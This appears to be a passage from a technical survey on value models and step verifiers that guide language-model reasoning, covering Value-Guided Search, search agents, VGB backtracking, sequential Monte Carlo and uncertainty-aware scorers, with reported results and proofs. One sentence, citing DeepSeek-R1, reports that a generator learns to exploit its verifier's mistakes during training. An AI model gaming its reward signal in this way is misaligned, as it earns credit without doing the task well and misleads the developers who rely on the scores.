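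These tests measured harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, with another model as the judge. Entropy may be a poorer guide in arithmetic, where a generator can assign high probability to a wrong result. If it gives the wrong result "28" a probability of 0.95 and "18" the remaining 0.05, the entropy is only about 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.0 that worked best in the experiments, so the value model would not be used to correct the mistake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later on.

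They also found that copied labels produced nearly uniform values across a response, much as Li's group found for critics in reinforcement learning. To fix this, they used a loss that requires only that the average of the scores over a response match its reward. The guided output improved on both models and both test sets, but the new loss doesn't guarantee that the best fit is a value. A network could bring the loss to zero with any early scores, as long as the last score made up the difference. The derivation that supports copied labels therefore doesn't apply to this loss, which is supported only by its results.

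### Why long reasoning has no natural steps

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and may try an idea, check it, drop it and start again. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the R1 model averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, and used more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which answers without this reasoning, averaged 711 tokens.

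Steps in a long reasoning trace are hard to separate. Earlier step verifiers often split solutions at line breaks, but a long trace can contain hundreds, some in the middle of a thought. The correctness of a step is also harder to define, because a false line does little damage if the model retracts it two lines later, and a sound line may belong to an approach the model soon abandons. A value model avoids both problems because it estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer, which is defined after any token.

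The other obstacle is the compute needed to label steps. If line breaks divide a trace into 300 steps, Math-Shepherd's eight rollouts per step would come to 2,400 completions. At 4,000 tokens each, labelling that one trace would take 9.6 million tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems its developers had with step verifiers. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people do not scale. The third problem concerns training, not guided decoding. The generator learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and retraining the verifier takes more computation and complicates the process. The paper says that step verifiers rank finished responses well and can assist a guided search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small for the extra computation.

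The same developers had trouble with value models. They tried Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and samples mostly from branches that have done well so far. They guided the search with a pretrained value model, then trained both the generator and the value model on the solutions it found before the next round. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so the developers capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search could then get stuck among mediocre options. Training a fine-grained value model was also "inherently difficult", which made it hard for the generator to improve from round to round. They conclude that tree search can help at test time with a pretrained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a challenge. They add that their failures do not show that either approach is unworkable.

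Code divides into steps more naturally than prose, and Zhoubian and colleagues treat each line of a program as one step. They keep the generator fixed, estimate the values of partial programs by repeated tree search, and use the resulting value model to direct later searches and choose the final program.

### Value-Guided Search

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made the fullest attempt to apply value models trained on final answers to long mathematical reasoning. (This Wang is not the first author of Math-Shepherd.) They did not need to define what counts as a step or judge individual steps.

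For each of about 50,000 problems, four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters generated a total of 14 solutions. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model generate one completion from each point, giving 56 completions per problem. They then dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, roughly a tenth of them, which left 2.5 million traces with over 30 billion tokens.

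Each completion was labeled correct, incorrect, or, if it ran past the length limit, incomplete. The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the label from every point in the completion. The label does not apply to the text before the cut, because a larger model often wrote part of it. The search uses the predicted probability of "correct" as its score, which estimates the chance that the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the completions will reach the right answer within the length limit.

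The method needs more labelling than an OVM but less than Math-Shepherd. It generates four extra completions per solution, regardless of the solution's length. Like an OVM, it never averages several completions from the same point.

The search works on blocks of 4,096 tokens. Each surviving partial solution gets two continuations, which the paper calls a beam width of 2, and the search keeps the better half of all candidates. At larger budgets, the team ran several smaller searches in parallel to keep the solutions varied. The final answer comes from a vote among the finished solutions, each weighted by its score. The DeepSeek models stop at 16,384 tokens, so a solution passes through at most four rounds of selection.

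The tests used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT. The table shows average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a budget of 256 solutions. The paper's abstract gives the budget for the headline result as 64, but its results table and main text give 256. The last column shows accuracy when the scores are used only to weight the votes of 256 independent solutions.

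| Scorer | Size | Search and weighted vote | Weighted vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1.5B | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| Whole-response scorer, same data | 1.5B | 42.3% | 40.6% |
| Math-Shepherd | 7B | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| None (majority vote) | – | – | 39.7% |

The value model beats majority voting by 6.0 points, of which 3.5 come from weighting the votes and 2.5 from steering. One problem equals 0.8 points, so the lead over search with Math-Shepherd is about five problems. Nearly all of that lead comes from three of the four competitions. On the fourth, AIME 2024, every search and the plain majority vote scored between 70.6% and 73.1%.

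For 63.9% of the problems, at least one of 256 independently sampled solutions was right. Even the best search therefore scored well below what a perfect choice among those samples would have achieved.

### Testing the steering itself

The value model's choices among unfinished solutions helped the search, beyond any benefit from the final vote. Wang and colleagues tested this by picking the surviving blocks at random while keeping the same block size, beam width and final weighted vote. Accuracy fell at every budget. When half the parallel searches used random choices and half used the value model, accuracy was roughly in between.

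The vote also mattered, because steering gave no clear gain over best-of-N when the search returned only its highest-scored solution. Earlier searches with step verifiers usually chose their answer this way, so some of their disappointing results may have come from the final selection rather than the steering.

On AIME 2024, the researchers tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets they tested, and accuracy declined as the blocks got shorter from there. Longer blocks also worked better for helpfulness, and Chen's group similarly found that a strong generator did best with a check at every third step.

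Two things could explain the decline. Sixteen tokens seldom change the chance of success by much, so the difference between two candidates' scores is mostly error. A full trace would also pass through 1,024 selections instead of four, and each selection discards half the candidates. The surviving candidates are then likely to descend from a few early blocks, leaving little variety for the final vote.

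The value model scores each block only once, at its end, so it added well under 1% to the compute used for generation. Guided solutions were also about 12% shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens against 12,793 for unguided ones. Up to half of the unguided solutions reached the length limit, and a value model that has learned to identify traces that will not finish can steer generation away from them.

### What the comparison with step verifiers shows

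The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the training data also differed. The value model was trained on millions of long traces from the generator it later guided, while neither step verifier was trained on such traces. Math-Shepherd's training solutions were short answers to GSM8K and MATH questions, written by much older models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek traces were too unlike the verifiers' training data.

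The last column of the table supports that explanation. The step verifiers barely improved on a plain majority vote even when they only had to weigh finished solutions, which step verifiers usually do well. Their scores seem to have carried little information about these texts at any stage, so their failure to guide generation is weak evidence against step labels.

The whole-response scorer is a useful control because it trained on the same data as the value model, but only to score right responses higher than wrong ones. Although it never learned to predict how a partial solution would turn out, it beat both step verifiers in the search with less than a quarter of their parameters. Training on long traces apparently helped more than step labels from other data. The value model beat the scorer by 3.4 points, which is a fairer measure of what learning values added, though both models rely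 on outcome labels.

Math-Shepherd's labels also come from rollouts, so the comparison with it does not test outcome labels against judged steps. A proper test would put step labels on the same 2.5 million traces, but hardly anybody could afford eight rollouts or one judgement per line. The experiment does show that outcome labels can train a useful value model on long traces, where nobody has yet applied step labels at the same scale.

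Search's gains over majority voting shrank with stronger generators. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With the 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. On AIME 2025, majority voting beat search with the larger model, 67.0% to 59.6%.

One likely reason is that the value model still estimated the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chances of success, not the larger model's. The budgets also differ, so this mismatch may not be the only cause of the narrowing. The team suggests retraining the value model on completions from a stronger model, which they think would take an acceptable amount of compute, but they do not test this in the paper.

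### Search agents

The work of agents that look things up is easier to divide for guidance, because each turn of the model is a step. Databricks AI Research's *KARL* (March 2026) applied Value-Guided Search to an agent that answers questions from a large collection of documents. On the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the agent must find the one person, place or thing that meets several conditions, with the evidence spread over about 100,000 web documents. It may take up to 200 steps.

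The researchers first trained the agent by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were right. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on the agent's own attempts, labeling every token the agent wrote with that attempt's outcome. Tokens from retrieved documents stayed in the input but were unlabeled. At each step the agent wrote two candidates, which could be search queries, summaries of its progress or final answers, and the search kept the one with the higher value.

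One attempt without guidance scored 59.6%, while seventeen guided attempts combined by a weighted vote scored 70.4%. As in the mathematics experiments, the weighted vote did better than both an unweighted vote and returning the highest-scored attempt. The guided searches also found more of the relevant documents, although the value model was not trained for that goal.

The 10.8 points combine the effects of steering and of voting over seventeen attempts, and *KARL* reports no test with random choices that would separate them. The closest comparison is with "parallel thinking", in which the agent makes several unguided attempts, then reads all the answers and writes a final one. With twenty attempts, this method scored 69.5%, which differs from the guided score by about two of the 230 test questions. The two methods used slightly different versions of the agent, and seventeen guided attempts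 with two candidates per step generate about as much text as 34 unguided ones. Steering by value worked for the agent, but it had no clear advantage over a simpler use of the same computation.

Parallel thinking also applies to more tasks than a weighted vote, which needs short answers that can match exactly. With parallel thinking, an agent can merge several long reports into one.

### Guiding the practice instead of the test

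*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the value model during training rather than at test time. The generator learns from value-guided solutions and can then solve problems without the value model or a search.

Liu's team build on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem, marks the final answers, and makes the better-than-average solutions more likely. If every solution in the group gets the same mark, GRPO has no training signal. Liu's team use groups of six solutions, three generated normally and three with a search. At set points in a searched solution, the generator proposes several next chunks, a value model scores them and their possible continuations, and the search repeatedly drops the lower-scoring half. The generator is also trained on the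 chosen chunks whose values are higher than that of the starting point or of its own first choice. This provides some training signal even when all six solutions get the same mark.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics test sets, with no search at test time.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.22% | 18.97% |
| GRPO | 25.26% | 36.82% |
| GRPO with value-guided search | 27.79% | 40.02% |

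Tree search alone did not always raise scores. The larger model scored 36.15% and 36.54% when trained with two earlier methods that add tree search, slightly below its score with plain GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, replacing a standard tree search with the halving procedure raised the average from 36.29% to 39.32%, and the extra training on chosen chunks added the remaining 0.70 points.

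The paper also proves that the searched solutions should be at least as good as ordinary ones if the values are exact. If each value is off by at most ε and the search intervenes at most K times, the chance of success falls by at most 2Kε. The best results came with K = 10, where an error of 0.05 makes this bound equal to 1. A probability can't fall by more than 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees little for a real value model.

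Measurements of the value model were mixed. Averaged over training, searched solutions earned more reward than direct ones, by 0.063 for the smaller generator and 0.054 for the larger. By the end of training, however, the value model's ranking of candidates for the 4-billion-parameter model correlated only weakly with their actual success (0.146, indistinguishable from zero on 35 problems), and its top choice was no better than average. The value model had probably gone out of date because it stayed frozen while the generator changed, which suggests that most of the benefit came earlier in training.

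Each result comes from a single training run. The search also slowed training, which took 20.1 hours for the larger generator, compared with 6.3 for plain GRPO. Both ran for 100 rounds, so it is unclear what plain GRPO would have achieved given 20.1 hours. Still, the result partly addresses the difficulty reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. At least at this small scale, a value model can improve a generator through search without the two having to improve each other in repeated rounds.

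### What models do without guidance

Much of the progress in mathematical reasoning has come from generators that need no outside scorer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its developers chose not to use outcome or step reward models. During training, the model began to verify its work, reconsider it and try alternatives within a single response. Training on outcome labels thus led the generator to do some of what guided search does from outside. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also trained on written examples of reasoning.

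The guided systems still score below the strongest unguided ones. On the four competitions used by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 69.8% in a single attempt, while the best guided result was 61.0% with 64 solutions. On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.9% without a value model, against 70.4% for the guided agent. Newer models have since overtaken both. These comparisons are between small open models and far more capable ones, so they do not show that guidance is useless. Value-Guided Search also improved on voting when its 1.5-billion-parameter generator had first been trained further with reinforcement learning.

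Guidance seems to have less to add as the generator improves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 86.7% with majority voting. For 90.0% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was correct. The competition has 30 problems, so a perfect judge choosing among those 64 attempts would have solved one more problem than majority voting.

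## What happens when the scoring model is wrong

A guided search fails once it has dropped every candidate that could still succeed, and generating more candidates can make this more likely. Suppose a scorer gives most wrong first steps in the baker's problem a score near 0.05, but gives one in fifty a score of 0.95, higher than any right step gets. The search keeps the eight candidates with the highest scores. If it generates 60 wrong steps, about one has the inflated score, which leaves seven places for right steps. If it generates 1,000, the same error rate produces about twenty inflated scores, and those steps fill all eight places, so no right step is kept.

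### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much scoring errors matter in practice. Yu and Wang had helped introduce the OVM two years earlier, so they were testing their own method. They compared guided search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently without a scorer. They judged both by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is right.

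The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned for GSM8K or MATH. An OVM guided one set of searches, and a step verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels guided the other.

Both scorers beat repeated sampling on both datasets with one returned solution but did worse than it with 32. On GSM8K, the step verifier started more than 20 points ahead, was behind at 16 solutions, and ended about 5 points behind. The OVM ended about 10 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the OVM at four solutions.

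The table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost against repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B. MATH problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. For the last two rows, the researchers left that level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
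| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are largest on the harder levels, where correct solutions are rare and guidance should save the most work. They are larger still on unfamiliar levels, where the OVM lost another 6.5 and 8.9 points and the step verifier lost only another 2.3 and 1.3.

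The step verifier lost more than the OVM on every level of MATH, and less on GSM8K. The experiment cannot show whether the labels caused this difference, because the two scorers had different training data. The OVM was trained on 50 or 100 solutions per problem from the generator it later guided, whereas the step verifier was trained on other models' solutions and guided a differently fine-tuned generator. Yu and colleagues found the Math-Shepherd data noisy, with some labels missing, and suspect that this hurt the step verifier. Both kinds of label come from final answers, so neither scorer was trained on judgements of whether individual steps were correct.

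The comparison also matches the methods by the number of solutions they return rather than by computation. The search generates eight continuations of each surviving partial solution per round, so returning 32 solutions takes roughly as much text as 256 independent attempts. Repeated sampling therefore did better at 32 solutions with about an eighth of the text. The search's early lead was over a single attempt, although it generated about as much text as eight attempts would have.

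### Failures of selection

Yu's team examined failed OVM searches with K = 64 and b = 8 to see whether generation or selection was at fault. They had the generator finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any completion was right. They attributed a failure to generation if some round produced no viable candidate, and to selection if a round produced viable candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and dataset, and failed most often in rounds with few viable candidates.

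These figures probably overstate how many of the failures were caused by the OVM's scoring errors. A candidate with 16 completions, each with only a 1% chance of success, counts as viable about 15% of the time. If all 64 candidates were like this, nine or ten would count as viable by luck. A search that kept any eight of the 64 would miss all of these about 27% of the time, even if the scores had no errors.

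A separate test covered only the first selection, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a viable first step among them, but the number of problems where the scorers kept a viable step rose only slightly and sometimes fell. Even when the search kept 16 candidates, the scorers did worse than perfect selection.

The team tried two remedies that rely less on the scores. The first randomly draws the candidates to keep, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the draw more even. With the OVM for DeepSeekMath, this raised selection accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH and 5.3 to 11.8 on the unfamiliar levels.

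On MATH, the highest temperature tested, τ = 10, worked best. OVM scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so at this temperature a candidate with the top score is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with the bottom score. Choosing eight candidates almost at random therefore kept a viable one more often than taking the OVM's top eight, probably because the top eight resemble one another and fail together.

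In the second remedy, the generator completes each candidate once and the OVM scores the finished solution. Using this score alone, without the partial solution's score, gave the best results. Selection accuracy rose by 1.8 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, and 6.0 and 2.5 on the unfamiliar levels. This takes a lot of computation because the generator has to finish all 64 candidates in every round. Yu's team tested both remedies only on individual selections, not in complete searches.

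### Why Value-Guided Search kept improving

Value-Guided Search, which chooses among blocks of 4,096 tokens, became more accurate as its budget grew and stayed ahead of majority voting throughout. This appears to contradict the result from Yu's team, partly because the two groups measure different things. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of one final answer, picked by weighted vote, while Yu's team report coverage.

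Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one solution is correct, so it favours varied solutions. Suppose repeated sampling gets 12 of 32 solutions right on one problem and 1 of 32 on another, while a search gets 30 and 0. Repeated sampling covers both problems, and the search covers only the first. A majority vote would probably solve only the first problem with either method, but more reliably with the search.

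Yu's team defend their use of coverage by arguing that it is the upper limit on accuracy, and that the two are equal when a program can recognise a right solution, as in theorem proving and some code generation. This is a good reason to use coverage for those tasks, but not for mathematics questions whose answers nobody can check. The Value-Guided Search results are also consistent with their finding, because the method's accuracy stayed well below the coverage of the same number of independent samples.

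Yu's search keeps one candidate in eight after every step, for up to 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH. Value-Guided Search makes at most four selections and keeps half of its candidates each time. Keeping half worked best at every budget Wang's group tried. Value-Guided Search also runs several searches in parallel, which limits the damage because an overrated block can take over only one of them. Splitting the search this way never hurt results, and it helped more as the budget grew.

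The amount of training data may matter too. Wang's value model was trained on 2.5 million long solutions, compared with about 750,000 shorter ones for an OVM on MATH. Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of the scorer or its training set, and they acknowledge that increasing either could reduce the problem.

### How small errors grow

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly separates the risk of failing to propose a good step from the risk of failing to pick it. A solution of L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the two risks add up to less than δ/L at each step. For example, a combined risk below 0.5% per step is enough for a 90% chance of success over 20 steps.

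A weak judge can reach a low error by repeating its comparisons, because the error falls as e^(−2rσ²), where r is the number of comparisons and σ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. If σ is 0.1, about 265 comparisons bring the error down to half a percent. Repeating doesn't help a trained value model, because it gives the same text the same score every time.

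*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) shows how much harm small, persistent errors can do under the token rule, which multiplies each token's probability by the value of the text with that token added. In its first example, a generator writes H letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a text is right if it contains no *c*. After h letters with no *c*, the true value is (2/3)^(H−h). The scorer gives this exact value unless the text so far ends in *a*, in which case it multiplies the value by 1 + ε.

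The token rule never picks c, because the score after it is 0. It should pick a and b equally often, but it picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% at ε = 0.1. A text of 100 letters then has 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, well within the usual spread of about 5 either way. A text of 10,000 letters has 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, but the usual spread is only 50, so guided texts of that length look almost nothing like a fair sample of right texts.

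In general, the average shifts by about εH/4 letters and the spread is √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 times the spread. The researchers prove that the distance between the guided and the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it is close to its maximum. In this example the error reduces variety but not accuracy, because every guided text is still right.

In the second example, the generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, but about 73% of the letters in a correct sample from the target distribution are 1s. The scorer gives each text the true value it had one letter earlier. This late score is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but it is the same for both candidate letters, so the token rule has no effect and half the letters are 1s. A learned scorer could behave like this if it recognises an error only from the step that follows. The late score can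 still show that the previous letter was a poor choice, which would help a search that can go back.

### Going back: the VGB walk

The paper's remedy is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It works on one text at a time and can delete tokens as well as add them:

1. Start from the question alone.
2. On each turn, do nothing with probability 1/2. (The proof needs these pauses.)
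3. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability times the score after it, as in the token rule. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the current text's score.
4. Pick one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.
5. After a fixed number of turns, return the text if it is a finished solution, and start again if not.

In the earlier example, the token weights after "4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 =" added up to 0.48, which was also the exact value of that text. Deletion has the same weight as all the next tokens combined, so half of the walk's moves from there are deletions. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives the text a score of 0.90 once "28" is added, although the weights of the tokens after that add up to only 0.05. The walk will often add "28", but 95% of its moves from there will delete it.

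The error cancels because VGB uses the same score to add a token and to remove one. Each text is linked to the texts that are one token longer, and each link has weight P(s′) × score(s′), where s′ is the longer text and P(s′) is the probability that the generator writes it. VGB picks links in proportion to these weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links.

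A finished solution links only to the text one token shorter. If the scorer gives finished solutions their true outcome, that link has weight P(s′) for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Correct solutions then appear in exactly the proportions in which the generator would write them. Errors in the scores of partial solutions don't change these proportions and only affect how long the walk takes.

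The main guarantee holds if finished solutions are scored by their true outcomes and every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The walk then takes about H²(1 + ε)⁴ turns, up to logarithmic factors. It may stop at an unfinished text, so it may need on the order of H restarts, which brings the total to about H³ turns. A modified version needs about H². The advantage over the token rule is that ε does not have to shrink as solutions get longer.

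True outcomes are available for code with tests, but not for a mathematics problem with an unknown answer. A second theorem doesn't need true outcomes, and it requires scores to be accurate only on average over partial solutions that lead to right answers, weighted by how often a perfect sampler would write them. However, the number of turns now grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that the walk gives most right solutions a probability not too far below what it should be.

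Rohatgi and colleagues also show that some more natural conditions, such as a small relative error on average over the generator's own texts or a small absolute error, are not enough for any efficient method. An OVM is trained to minimise squared error averaged over the generator's own solutions. On a hard problem, a score of 0.01 for a true value of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the training loss, although it is ten times too high. A well-trained OVM may therefore fall outside both guarantees.

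The compute required is also a serious obstacle for long reasoning. For 10,000 tokens, H² is 100 million turns. Moving by blocks makes H much smaller, but the algorithm then has to sample many blocks for each move because it cannot list every possible block.

The experiments are on small tasks, mostly with trained scorers:

- On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than the token rule, and its lead grew with length.
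- On a task where the score is hard to learn at many positions, VGB found right answers in less time than the token rule.
- A small model wrote balanced brackets after an unusual opening. VGB was compared with block-by-block methods at many settings, and none of those settings was better in both accuracy and variety.
- Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, with little difference in the types of object or the share of distinct test cases.
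- The same model wrote sentences without the letter "e", with a simple formula in place of a trained scorer. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method.

VGB generally needed more computation than the methods it beat. In practice, the researchers stopped the walk at the first finished text, which was faster but is not covered by the proofs. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning.

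### Sequential Monte Carlo with approximate scores

Sequential Monte Carlo prunes less aggressively than beam search. It keeps N partial solutions, called particles. In each round, the generator adds one step to each particle, and the method weights each particle by its new score divided by its old one. It then draws N particles at random in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, so particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

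The four first steps of the baker's problem have scores of 0.80, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.05. Beam search with b = 2 always drops the third step, "30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags' worth sold", although that step can lead to the answer. Sequential Monte Carlo weights the steps in proportion to their new scores, because all four start from the same question and so have the same old score. With four particles, it keeps at least one copy of the third step 52% of the time.

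Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how accurate the scores must be for guided decoding to work. With exact values, the score of a partial solution equals the average score after the next step. With a Bellman error of ε, the two can differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. For a solution of T steps, they prove that in the worst case any method needs time that grows as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 100, this factor is about 2 at ε = 0.01, 575 at ε = 0.1 and 550 billion at ε = 0.5.

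If the Bellman error is no more than a constant divided by the length T, the exponential growth disappears. Sequential Monte Carlo then needs time proportional to L⁶T²/δ, where δ is the acceptable error in the output distribution and L is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. If one step takes the score from 0.80 to 0.05, L is at least 16, and 16⁶ is about 17 million. A score of exactly 0 violates the assumption that L is finite. The theorem shows how running time grows with length but does not give a practical estimate of that time.

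This result is compatible with VGB's guarantee, which allows a constant error, because that guarantee limits how far each score is from the true value, while the Bellman error compares only neighbouring scores. If each score is 10% too high relative to the next, the mismatches can multiply over 100 steps and make the first score wrong by a factor of nearly 14,000.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, replace the worst-case condition on the scores with an average one. They bound the distance between the method's output distribution and the correct one by

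√(H² × C × (D + 1) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true chance of success, and D measures the average error of the scores. The number of particles must grow with H² to keep this bound constant, but the particles can run in parallel, whereas VGB has to make its moves one after another.

The same paper proves that even with perfect scores, plain sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, because the particles compete for places. The token rule needs only one particle in that case. The paper also proves that when the scores are wrong by a constant factor, every method that chooses its particles without using later scores needs a number that grows almost as fast as log H.

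The researchers tested sequential Monte Carlo on MATH-500 with a small Qwen2.5 generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer and N = 32, running each problem 100 times. It was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average did not come from large gains on some problems outweighing losses on others.

The theory predicted accuracy poorly. On ten problems, the researchers varied how extreme the scores were and compared the resulting error with accuracy. Accuracy was often higher when the error was larger. They suspect that more extreme scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some of the right ones. Losing right solutions raises the theory's error measure, which penalises any departure from the full range of right solutions, but it does not harm a user who needs only one.

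*Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a revision step to the method, which proposes replacements for low-scoring particles and accepts or rejects each one by a Metropolis–Hastings test, a standard rule that keeps the sampling consistent with the target distribution. On 82 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the version with revision kept improving as the budget grew, while best-of-N and plain sequential Monte Carlo soon stopped.

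### Scorers that report their own reliability

Yu and colleagues suggest that a measure of uncertainty could show when not to trust a score. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the scorer, BetaPRM, gives two numbers for each partial solution. One is the estimated chance of success, μ, and the other is a concentration, κ, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

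√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

At μ = 0.7, this is 0.20 for κ = 4 and 0.05 for κ = 99.

The training data record how many of 16 completions from each partial solution succeeded. A standard verifier learns to predict the fraction that succeeded, while BetaPRM learns to give the observed count a high probability. An OVM could not learn reliability from this part of the training, because it has only one outcome label per partial solution, and the probability of a single success under the Beta model is μ, whatever the value of κ.

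The tests used mathematics problems with images. When choosing among 16 finished solutions, BetaPRM was on average 1.29 to 3.37 points more accurate than a standard step verifier, depending on the base model. BetaPRM also used a different selection rule, which penalised solutions with many uncertain steps.

The reliability estimates can also save computation. The researchers generated solutions in small batches and stopped once the leading solution's cautious score was higher than every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise, they went back to a doubtful step in one rival and sampled new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

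Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out a source of error that BetaPRM does not address. If one generator supplied the training labels and the scorer is used with another, then

score − V₂ = (score − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂),

where V₁ is the value for the first generator and V₂ the value for the second. The first bracket is the scorer's own error. The second is the difference between the generators, and it makes scores too high when the first generator was the stronger one. In their tests with a weaker generator, the scores were indeed too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

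BayesianPRM makes several predictions for each partial solution and averages them. A small network gives more weight to the predictions it expects to be reliable, and a second adjustment gives more weight to the lower ones. If two equally reliable predictions are 0.9 and 0.6, the plain average is 0.75, while a moderate adjustment gives 0.68. This second adjustment depends on disagreement between the predictions, so it does nothing when they are all too high by the same amount. It would also move the score in the wrong direction if the new generator were stronger than the old one.

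BayesianPRM's scores were closest to measured success rates on four sets of problems with images, with an average squared error of 0.173, against 0.209 for a standard verifier and 0.225 for BetaPRM. When each scorer chose among 16 finished solutions, accuracy was 56.5% with BayesianPRM, 55.7% with BetaPRM and 55.0% with the standard verifier. BetaPRM chose slightly better than the standard verifier even though its scores were less accurate on 14 of 16 measures, so ranking again mattered more than accurate probabilities. Neither the BayesianPRM team nor the BetaPRM team tested its scorer in a beam search.

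## Learning step-level scores from final-answer labels

Outcome labels can reveal where solutions go wrong, though more slowly than step labels. In a thousand solutions to the baker's problem, nearly all that write 48 − 30 = 28 will reach a wrong answer, while most that write 48 − 30 = 18 will reach the right one, which suggests that the error is in the subtraction. It is less clear whether enough outcome labels can always replace step labels, or whether step labels sometimes contain information that final answers never reveal.

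### Splitting a total into steps

Jia and colleagues, who also proved that advantages are safe rewards for training, consider data in which each solution comes with only its total reward R. They assume that R is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps. Their method looks for a reward function r whose step rewards add up to the observed totals, by minimising

sum over solutions of (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)².

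Let r̂ be the best fit. Their Theorem 1 limits the error from using r̂ in place of the true rewards to judge any generator π:

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N).

- J(π) is the average true total that π earns, and J_r̂(π) is its average total under the fitted rewards.
- H is the number of steps in a solution, and N is the number of solutions in the data.
- M is the number of candidate reward functions. Squaring it only doubles its logarithm, so a large set of candidates costs little.
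- δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ≲ hides a constant factor.
- C measures state-action coverage. For every situation and step, divide how often π reaches that situation and takes that step by how often the data do. C is the largest of these ratios.

Reaching an error of ε therefore requires on the order of H³ × C × log(M/δ)/ε² solutions. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the length takes eight times as many. r̂ can then assign step rewards to a second set of solutions, for use with any training method that expects step rewards.

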